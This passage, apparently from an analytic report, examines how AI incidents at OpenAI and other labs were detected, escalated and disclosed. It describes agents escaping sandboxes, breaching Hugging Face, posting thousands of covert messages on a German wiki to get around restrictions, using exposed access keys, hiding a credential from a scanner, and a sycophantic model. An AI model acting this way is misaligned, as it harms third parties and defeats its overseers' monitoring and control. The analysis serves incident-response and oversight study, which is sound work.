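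An event's classification also determines who hears about it and how soon. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) quotes a September statement from OpenAI, made after outsiders revealed that its agents had posted thousands of messages on a German wiki. The company wrote, "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question", and said it had communicated its findings in research publications. The Hugging Face breach had damaged the security of two companies, so it went through the ordinary incident process, and OpenAI disclosed it the day after making the link.

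A researcher can reasonably collect more examples before publishing, but an incident responder has to decide within hours whether something needs to stop. If a company treats misbehaviour as a research finding, it may be nobody's job to check whether it is still happening. However, OpenAI's statement was mainly about public disclosure, and it doesn't prove that the team in May kept its observation to itself for this reason.

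OpenAI now plans to add a procedure for misalignment to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a test or allow it to restart. The rule on pausing would have mattered on 27 June, when on-call staff advised on whether to stop the test. OpenAI does not say who had the final say.

### How anomalies become normal

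Even people who know about a problem can stop seeing it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of the shuttle's boosters had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape.

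Engineers had found damage to these rings after earlier flights, beginning in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. Each time, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, analysed the problem and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Each safe return seemed to confirm their conclusion and made the next instance of damage look familiar. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather, but NASA managers challenged their evidence and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. Vaughan concluded that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. Their idea of acceptable risk had shifted in small steps, each with a reasonable justification.

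Parts of this resemble what happened at OpenAI. The company says that *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score, is a long-standing problem in all leading language models, and that it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has seen. People who regularly see models cheat will find one more instance unremarkable, even if the method now involves leaving a closed environment. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi makes this complaint about another of the company's models, arguing that people have "become numb" to misaligned models and respond only when the misbehaviour interferes with a planned use.

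The comparison is limited because NASA's engineers and managers discussed the damaged rings openly for years, whereas the OpenAI leaders in charge on 5 July did not know about the message board. Another of Vaughan's ideas, *structural secrecy*, fits the leaders' lack of knowledge better. She used the term to describe how specialisation and the summarising of reports keep information from people who need it, without anyone intending to hide it.

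Her evidence is also limited because she reconstructed one disaster in great detail, already knowing how it ended. Organisations routinely accept small departures from a design, and a study of a disaster cannot show how often this does no harm. Normalisation of deviance is therefore more useful for prompting a review of past exceptions than for predicting which will end badly.

### Why employees stay silent

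A warning may also stop because the person who has it decides not to speak. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively, for example as troublemakers. Some also thought that speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small, and the study relied on people's memories of their own motives, so the 85% is not an estimate for AI companies or for employees in general.

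An AI company that receives few internal warnings should not assume that it has few problems, because employees may not report the ones they see. Amy Edmondson compared nursing teams at two hospitals in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) and found higher rates of detected medication errors in teams whose members rated their leaders more highly. She suggested that these teams were more willing to discuss their mistakes, not that they made more of them. She studied only eight teams, and other differences between them could have contributed to the result.

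DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times story, describes emails in which two OpenAI employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They sent the emails months before the models broke out of their tests. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra safeguards followed.

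If this account is right, the warning reached the top and stopped there. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the breach, a weakness close to the subject of the emails. But the emails concerned monitoring in general and do not show that executives knew about the message board. The account relies on unnamed employees and on messages that reporters saw but the public has not. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues.

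What happens to people who raise concerns can influence whether others do. In October 2026, AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", and that the three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and disagree openly. Two of the three had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

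The three have an interest in how others see their dismissal, and nobody has measured its effect on their colleagues. But any deterrent effect doesn't depend on whether OpenAI was justified. Employees who don't know which conduct led to a dismissal may avoid a wide range of conduct, including some that the company wants. There is also evidence of openness, since the letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development. But signing a petition with hundreds of others is less risky than telling one's own manager that a test should stop.

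### The routes open to OpenAI's employees

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, was in force throughout these events. It sets very different procedures for misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or an intentional violation of the company's AI policies, and for *AI safety concerns*, which are good-faith concerns that a product or model could harm customers, third parties or society.

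A credible allegation of a legal or policy violation goes to an investigation team. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. An investigator then collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. The employee who made the report receives an update within 30 days, except in unusual circumstances.

Employees are to discuss AI safety concerns through normal business channels first, since judging a concern often requires detailed knowledge of the work. An employee who is uncomfortable with that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team at any time or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance then consults experts. It may conclude that the right people are already making the decision, or it may take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory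 Group (an internal group of safety leaders) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this review has no comparable deadlines and is not a formal investigation.

The review is meant to find out whether the right decision-makers have enough information, and at OpenAI in early July they did not. If someone on the team that saw the message board in May had used this route, a reviewer might have discovered that the people in charge of incident response did not know about the board. But employees use such a route only if they already think something is wrong and others are not dealing with it. An employee who regards an observation as a routine research finding has no reason to contact Compliance.

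The policy forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith and requires managers to escalate issues promptly. Employees may report to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first, for example through the California attorney general's hotline. But unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, counts as misconduct. An employee who wants advice from an outside safety researcher therefore has to know which conversations the company has authorised. The three dismissed researchers complained that staff could no longer tell what such limits were.

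### Warnings that led to action

Internal warnings sometimes stop work at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company had released to a limited group of its staff. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on a public website. Other researchers saw and used the results before OpenAI took the entry down. In another, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

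OpenAI paused access to the model because of incidents like these. It built new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases with the new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything the monitor missed as low severity.

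The account appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, but the pause came earlier, because staff had already had access back for several weeks. So in the same spring and summer, OpenAI withdrew one model for escaping its sandbox but let a test continue in which other agents were misusing a server. It might have treated the two cases differently because the withdrawn model was already under close monitoring in a limited release, one of that model's failures was visible to the public, and OpenAI had planned for the option of pausing access. OpenAI does not say who raised the alarm or how many people had to agree, so the case shows that the company was willing to accept the drawbacks of a pause, but not that its escalation routes worked well.

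Some errors are easier to escalate because a computer can check for them. In spring 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an automated check had found that some models' written reasoning had been accidentally graded during training. Such grading could teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable without improving its behavior. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer judged that OpenAI's follow-up inquiry removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about the error.

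An automated check of this kind doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is normal, because it tests only whether the grading system received the reasoning. Responders on 27 June could not have used an equally simple check to decide whether a model in a hacking test had gone too far.

Without a reliable check, the same kind of error can recur. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two technical errors that exposed reasoning during the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic noticed one, which affected a fairly small number of training episodes. The other went unnoticed for a long time, also affected Claude Sonnet 4.6, and exposed about 8% of the reasoning in Claude Mythos's training. Finding the smaller error gave Anthropic a chance to look for others like it, and Redwood argues that the company should have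 reworked its development process then.

Later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns, as DT Next's story also reports. By then the Hugging Face breach was public and OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models. Researchers who raised similar concerns in the spring would have found management much less receptive.

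### A disagreement over whether to call the police

People still dispute where one warning at OpenAI stopped. In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenes of gun violence over several days. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, an automated system flagged the conversations and about a dozen employees examined them. Some thought the threat might be real and wanted to inform the Canadian police. Others doubted that it met the company's standard for doing so, "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police. In February 2026 eight people died in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the police identified the user as the suspect.

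The company handled detection, triage and containment internally, and employees argued openly about what to do next. A plausible threat with no date was unlikely to meet the standard. Its two conditions exist because a visit from the police can distress or endanger someone who was only writing fiction, and ChatGPT has an enormous number of users. The shooting does not prove that the decision was unreasonable on the evidence available in June 2025. Judging that would require knowing how many similar conversations OpenAI reviewed and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone.

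Accounts differ on who made the decision. According to Fortune (2026), the employees debated among themselves and decided not to contact the authorities. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* and Financial Express both attribute the decision to management. All three rely on the same Wall Street Journal report, so the agreement between two of them is not strong evidence that management decided. Lawsuits described in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies.

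If the employees themselves decided not to contact the police, OpenAI would need to lower its threshold for doing so or train them better to apply the existing one. If senior staff overruled them, a new threshold would achieve little unless the company also changed who has the final say.

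## When outsiders find or publish the incident

An affected party may report an incident, users may complain about it, or journalists and independent researchers may publish it. A company may also search its own records after a competitor discloses a similar incident. Exposure sometimes leads a company to investigate, and sometimes only to disclose an incident it already knew about.

### Reports from affected parties

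Affected parties have a strong reason to report an incident, but they often cannot tell what caused it. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in, but linked it to OpenAI's agents only after the two companies compared evidence. OpenAI (2026) then announced a review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check what the models had done on both companies' networks. Hugging Face's evidence therefore helped detect the incident and widened an investigation OpenAI had already opened.

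Other affected parties don't report an incident because they never notice it. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents entered a New South Wales government website without authorisation and obtained non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. After a 48-hour review, the company told the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, more than three months after the event. This was the sixth Australian government site that OpenAI had notified since the start of September.

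### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. By 2026, it had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. That spring, according to the researchers who later investigated, OpenAI gave a group of agents timed tasks that involved looking up facts on the web. The agents had permission to read websites but not to post on them. They discovered that some old wiki software accepted their text anyway, and used DseWiki to pass answers to one another and share ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

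The researchers reconstructed most of the timeline from the wiki's edit history. Willison (2026) summarises the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, and SiliconANGLE adds the visits from OpenAI's network.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents made test edits on a different wiki |
| 24 May | Agents first succeeded in writing to DseWiki |
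| 2 June | The wiki's moderator noticed apparent spam and cleaned it up |
| 16 June | Agents began a week of about 13,000 edits |
| 19 June | Agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ" |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco browsed the site |
| 22 June | The agents stopped editing |
| 1–2 July | Agents made a last burst of edits on another topic |
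| Late August | Independent researchers found the edits |
| 4 September | The researchers published their report, and Reuters reported it |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledged the incident |

The moderator noticed the edits more than two months before the researchers did, but did not recognise them as an AI incident. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that the moderator spent tens of hours, over six weeks of evenings, deleting pages one by one. At the peak, the agents created about 400 pages a day and the moderator removed about 100. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name, and removing spam is routine on a wiki.

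The researchers were looking for this kind of activity. Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, worked with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. After the Hugging Face breach, they wondered whether other agents had left traces on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, an AI model, which kinds of website an agent with read-only access might be able to write to. Its suggestions included early wikis, and a follow-up question produced the name of the software family that DseWiki uses.

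Their evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial but strong. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and the visits from OpenAI's network came just before the editing stopped. Published totals vary because people counted different things. SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki and 18,000 across all the sites in the original report, while Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki.

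OpenAI confirmed the connection a day after publication. In a post on X quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026), the company wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. It had considered the wiki incident similar to misalignment it had already described in safety documents. But according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), the company did not immediately respond when asked what it had known or why it had waited.

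### What OpenAI knew, and the dispute over a wider inquiry

The visits on 21 June suggest that someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki eleven weeks before the public did. The researchers think employees found the activity and shut the agents down. The timing supports this, although the agents' tasks could also have ended then by coincidence. If OpenAI intervened, it may not have fully blocked agents from editing the wiki, because agents edited it again on 1 July.

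Senior people may have learned of it much later. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September), Seetharaman and Satter cite two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach. This fits the June visits if the employees who looked at the wiki did not tell the officials, or if the officials did not see its importance.

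The more serious dispute is whether people inside OpenAI obstructed an investigation. Four people told Reuters that some of the company's investigators saw a broader pattern of agent activity and wanted to examine it more closely, but that others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted their efforts to widen the inquiry. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." The spokesperson added that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

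The spokesperson denied only that the legal team had discouraged investigation of a single incident. The sources alleged that lawyers and others had resisted widening an inquiry. Both accounts could be accurate if, for example, the lawyers accepted an inquiry into the wiki but opposed a search for similar cases, or if most of the opposition came from managers. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, also describes the denial as specific and "quite narrow".

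The sources also warrant caution, because they are anonymous and Reuters does not say what the advisers told the investigators. In August OpenAI was still dealing with a breach at another company and preparing a technical report about it. If someone decided to finish that work first, they could have seen this as setting priorities, while an investigator who wanted to look further saw it as obstruction. The public evidence is not enough to tell which description is right.

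Commentators also disagree about whether the silence amounted to a cover-up. Willison finds the idea baffling because the evidence was already on dozens of public websites. His argument is weakened by the obscurity of those sites, since no outsider is known to have connected the edits with OpenAI before late August. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that it was a cover-up. His main evidence is OpenAI's reply of 31 August to a letter from two members of Congress, which he says left out the wiki although one of their questions clearly covered it. Pat Ryan, one of the two members, makes a slightly different complaint in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. He says they asked whether OpenAI knew of similar cases and the company refused to answer their questions.

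Whether OpenAI refused to answer or gave a misleading answer, a direct question from two legislators did not lead to public disclosure, but a newspaper report did within a day. The legislators could ask only in general terms, whereas the researchers had published the edits themselves, so OpenAI had little left to withhold.

It is harder to say whether the press also caused OpenAI to tell regulators. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, the news story affected only what OpenAI told the public.

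Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face breach would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. This argument has some merit. The main editing stopped on 22 June, five days before on-call staff advised against halting the test in which agents were misusing a package server. Those staff might have taken the alert more seriously if they had known that other agents had just built a message board to get around their restrictions. But a message to colleagues would have been enough to tell them. Public disclosure might have helped by informing everyone, including the staff responding to the alert, though it is impossible to know whether they would have acted differently.

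### What followed publication

The published wiki report prompted outsiders to search much more widely. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the report's data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd usernames and phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he was sharing more sites within hours. Swarmchasers, an online group he belongs to, soon said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds were small, and the volunteers had not yet linked most of the sites to any company.

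Other searches produced different totals. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six sets of investigators in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group had credible finds on 23. The reporters could not verify every claim, but everyone they interviewed agreed that there were more than ten. The sites included link-shortening services at two universities and a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher set up in 2008.

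The searches also revealed different behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes agents that looked for access keys people had accidentally exposed online and used them to collect crime statistics from an FBI website. The statistics were public, and the researchers said the agents had only got around restrictions on automated access. But using another person's key is a different problem from leaving notes on a wiki, and someone who had studied only DseWiki might have missed it.

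OpenAI acknowledged the incident after it was published. It said on 9 September that it was carrying out a broader review and had not found anything else as serious or extensive as the Hugging Face breach. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis and was among the people most directly affected, said that OpenAI had not contacted him.

By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). OpenAI put the cost at more than $500,000 a day, or at least $15 million over a month. OpenAI's inquiry into Hugging Face had already led it to other cases, so the wiki story does not account for all of this work. Outside pressure may have made the review larger or faster, but OpenAI has not explained how it decided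 on the review's size or speed.

Outsiders could hardly have found some of the incidents. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, a Turkish newspaper report, describes how agents copied 53 images from OpenAI's training data to public image-hosting sites. ChatGPT users had originally uploaded the images. Anyone with the direct link could open them, but the sites did not list them. OpenAI had removed the information linking the images to accounts, so it could not warn the affected users, who had no way to notice the incident themselves.

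Without waiting for OpenAI to contact it, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, investigated whether agents had affected its own sites in a similar way. It published the results on 5 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes its statement at length. Almost all the edits the foundation attributed to OpenAI's agents were tests in areas set aside for experiments. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. Agents also tried and failed to use Etherpad, a public note-taking tool, for the same purpose.

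Wikimedia found that agents had sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search a large public database, and that this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The outage was much easier to detect than its cause. According to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), the foundation was concerned about the effort needed to investigate the activity and identify who was responsible.

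News of one incident led Wikimedia to look for others. It found a few troubling attempts among a great deal of ordinary automated traffic, but no evidence that agents had compromised its systems or coordinated with one another there. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation also published a list of the edits, so other people can check that part of its findings.

Security companies also joined the search. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, began an investigation after reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked the Australian government and the US Department of Education. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the startup identified 55 targeted websites within days. Most of the data the agents collected was public. A firm that sells investigations benefits from the attention,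 which helps explain why it was willing to do the work but is also a reason to check its conclusions.

### When one company's disclosure prompts another to look

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach had a clearer effect on Anthropic than the wiki story had on OpenAI. The disclosure prompted the July look-back review, in which Anthropic found three break-ins it had not known about.

A competitor's disclosure is easier to investigate than a general accusation because it describes a specific failure. Anthropic knew to search for tests with an unexpected connection to the internet, whereas a newspaper claim that AI companies are careless would have given its staff nothing to search for. But a company may look only for what its competitor has already found, as Anthropic did in its searches.

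Outside evaluators, who test models on behalf of AI companies or governments, have also reported problems of this kind. OpenAI published an account of incidents during third-party cyber evaluations, in which a badly configured test environment let models reach the public internet. It promised to review its own approach in the following weeks. A company that examines only its own systems would miss such cases, because the evaluator holds some of the relevant records.

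Meta has also disclosed an incident, and The Indian Express lists Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI as companies whose agents had been involved in breaches since May 2026. Google confirmed an incident after a report in The Wall Street Journal. But the order of these announcements is weak evidence of what caused them. A company may publish after a competitor because the competitor's case led it to search for its own incidents, or because it already had a finding and expected less criticism once another company had disclosed one. Google could have detected and investigated its incident long before the newspaper's report.

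Anthropic's case is stronger because the company published when it began searching and when it found the incidents. Without both dates, an outsider can't tell whether a disclosure alerted the company to a problem or only made a known problem easier to talk about.

### Complaints from users

Users are the most likely to notice when a new version of a model behaves badly in ordinary conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in its postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. These effects could matter a great deal to someone in distress.

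OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users began posting examples of absurd praise from the model, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its account, OpenAI mentions both user complaints and the results of its own monitoring, which came at the same time, so it is difficult to say which led to detection.

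Before the release, some of OpenAI's own expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Those tests' results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

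The testers' unease was an accurate warning, but the company could not easily compare it with its figures. When experts notice something odd, the company has good reason to look more closely, even if they cannot yet explain it. A vague impression from a few people is still weak evidence on its own, and a company that delayed every release because of one would release very little. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over qualitative concerns like the testers', even when the measurements look good.

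User reactions were also part of the cause. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believes this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People often enjoy agreement, so they may reward it in a single conversation and object only when they see it repeated across many. A company that waits for complaints could therefore miss a fault that most customers like.

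Users helped expose several incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, they found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it without approval and that the company reversed the change once people pointed it out.

In May, Grok began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions on X, the social network where it answers users in public. xAI traced this to an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company said publicly the next day that someone had circumvented the review process for such changes. It promised to publish the instructions, tighten the review process and set up a 24-hour monitoring team to respond to problems that automated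 systems missed, which suggests that those systems had not dealt with this one.

A more serious incident followed in July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. In an apology on 12 July, xAI said that an update, active for 16 hours, had made Grok likely to imitate other people's posts on X, including extremist ones. Staff experimented with removing parts of Grok's instructions to find which were responsible. The instructions they identified included one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said it observed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July and immediately began investigating. It did not say whether employees or users saw them first, though the distinction may matter little because the posts were public.

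The companies wrote these postmortems about their own conduct, and xAI's claim that an unnamed employee acted without permission is difficult to verify. It is easier to confirm that OpenAI and xAI responded within hours or days, which they did because anyone could see and reproduce the behaviour. The wiki was also public, but its only reader was one moderator, and OpenAI's customers had no reason to know it existed.

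### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Research on corporate fraud offers broader evidence on who exposes problems that companies have not disclosed. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases mainly from shareholder lawsuits against companies with more than $750 million in assets. The company's own management or board was the first to expose the alleged fraud in about a third of cases.

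The remaining cases had no dominant source. Employees outside top management revealed 17% of them, and the media and industry regulators each revealed 13%. Auditors, who examine companies' accounts, revealed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator, revealed only 7%, although both have an official duty to look for fraud.

The paper suggests that access to information and incentives explain much of this pattern. Employees learn about a fraud in the course of their work, whereas a regulator has to look for it. But employees who report fraud risk their careers. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards matter.

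The wiki case is similar. METR and Redwood Research had official access to OpenAI for their review of the Hugging Face breach, but Mowshowitz points out that the period they examined began on 26 June, four days after the main editing on DseWiki had stopped. Researchers using public websites found the editing instead, and current or former insiders appear to have told Reuters what happened within the company. OpenAI set the terms of the review, and reviewers permitted to examine one incident have little opportunity to find another, so this is no criticism of their skill.

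Fraud is an imperfect comparison because somebody usually commits it deliberately and tries to hide it. An AI company may not know that its agents have done anything wrong, and would often want to find out. Managers in a fraud case may also be the culprits, which makes it more surprising that they were willing to report a third of the cases. AI companies might therefore find a larger share of their own incidents, especially when the main evidence is in private logs, but the fraud study cannot show whether they do.

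### Why public cases exaggerate the role of exposure

Nearly all the cases in this section are known because somebody published them. If a company finds an incident, investigates it and fixes the cause without telling anyone, outsiders cannot count it. Incidents that outsiders discover are much more likely to become public. A list of public cases therefore makes exposure look like a more common trigger than it is.

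The size of this distortion depends on how often companies publish what they find themselves. Let *e* be the true share of investigations that exposure triggers, and let *q* be the chance that any other investigation becomes public. If every investigation triggered by exposure becomes public, the share of public cases that exposure appears to have triggered is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *q*).

A company that discloses more of its investigations can appear to depend less on outside pressure, even if it hasn't changed how it decides what to investigate. Suppose a company carries out 1,000 investigations, 50 of them (5%) because outsiders exposed the incident. If it publishes 2% of the other 950, the public will learn of those 19 and all 50 exposed cases, so exposure will seem to have triggered 72% of the investigations. If it publishes half of the other 950, that figure drops to about 10%.

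Company accounts can distort the record in the opposite direction, because a company has an incentive to say that it was already investigating when a journalist called, and outsiders can rarely check. Dates can help show what prompted an investigation. OpenAI said it had discovered some of the incidents it published in September as early as May. If that is accurate, the September press coverage can't be the reason it detected them.

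There are also incidents that nobody has found. For corporate fraud, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of cases are normally detected. The paper compares other companies with former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditing firm that collapsed in 2002. After the collapse, new auditors, investors and the press examined those clients unusually closely. If the clients were no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud found among them would reflect the closer scrutiny. The estimate depends on that assumption, which the paper tests but cannot prove.

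A simpler method is to compare two searches. If one group of researchers finds 40 affected websites, another finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the second group has found half of the first group's sites. If the searches were independent, the second group probably found about half of all the sites, so the total would be around 100. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations.

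This method would probably underestimate the total for OpenAI's agents. Many of the volunteers searched for usernames and phrases from DseWiki, so their lists overlap partly because they used the same clues, and those searches would have missed agents that left different traces. OpenAI's search of its own logs is a much more independent source. If the company published how many of the organisations it alerted were already on outsiders' lists, researchers could make a far better estimate of how much outsiders miss.

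## Reputation as a reason to investigate and a reason not to

The chance that outsiders will discover an incident can affect whether a company investigates it. A company that worries about its reputation may investigate so that it can fix the problem and explain it before anyone else does. It may also choose not to investigate, because the findings could later embarrass it.

### Reputation, liability and harm

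*Reputational risk* is the chance that an event will make a company look worse to people whose trust it needs. Customers may leave, for example, or skilled staff may resign. *Legal liability* is an obligation to pay damages or a penalty, or to obey another order from a court or regulator. Concern about harm differs from both because it doesn't depend on anyone finding out who was responsible.

These motives can lead to different actions. Suppose an AI agent copies a hospital's patient records to a server that outsiders are very unlikely to find. The reputational risk is small, but the patients are in danger until someone deletes the copy. If the agent instead posts a crude joke from a company's public account, the reputational risk is large, though the harm may be trivial.

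Disclosure can protect a company's reputation while adding to its liability, because organisations that hear of a break-in from the company responsible also learn whom they could sue. Ruberry (2026), in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*, reported that the company faced growing legal risk from cyber incidents linked to its models after it alerted more than 100 organisations.

### The case for each view

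One argument that reputation encourages investigation is that an inquiry costs a company little compared with the reputational damage it can prevent. A company doesn't control who finds its incidents, and an agent that enters someone else's system leaves evidence there. If the victim finds that evidence first, a company that never investigated can't say what happened or whether it is over, and has to explain why it didn't notice. The fault may also recur, and the public is likely to be less forgiving of a second incident with the same cause.

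Concern for reputation can also be a reason not to investigate, because an inquiry leaves a dated record of what went wrong, who knew and what staff recommended. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, quote a lawyer who wants to avoid a written report that lists nine improvements when the client will make only three. If one of the other six would have prevented a later attack, the report becomes evidence of negligence. A manager who thinks this way can avoid creating such a record, without hiding anything, by turning down an investigation that nobody has required.

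### A model of the choice

A small model can show how both views might be right. Its numbers are invented, so it is an illustration and not evidence about any company. Suppose a company has a signal that something may be wrong, and let *q* be the chance that outsiders will find the incident. The company has three options:

- It can ignore the signal. If outsiders find the incident, the company loses 100, so the expected cost is 100*q*.
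- It can investigate silently. The inquiry costs 4 and yields lessons worth 10, but the loss rises to 130 if outsiders find the incident, because the company knew and said nothing. The expected cost is 130*q* + 4 − 10, or 130*q* − 6.
- It can investigate and disclose. Disclosure costs 40 in lost reputation, so the total is 40 + 4 − 10 = 34, whatever outsiders would have found.

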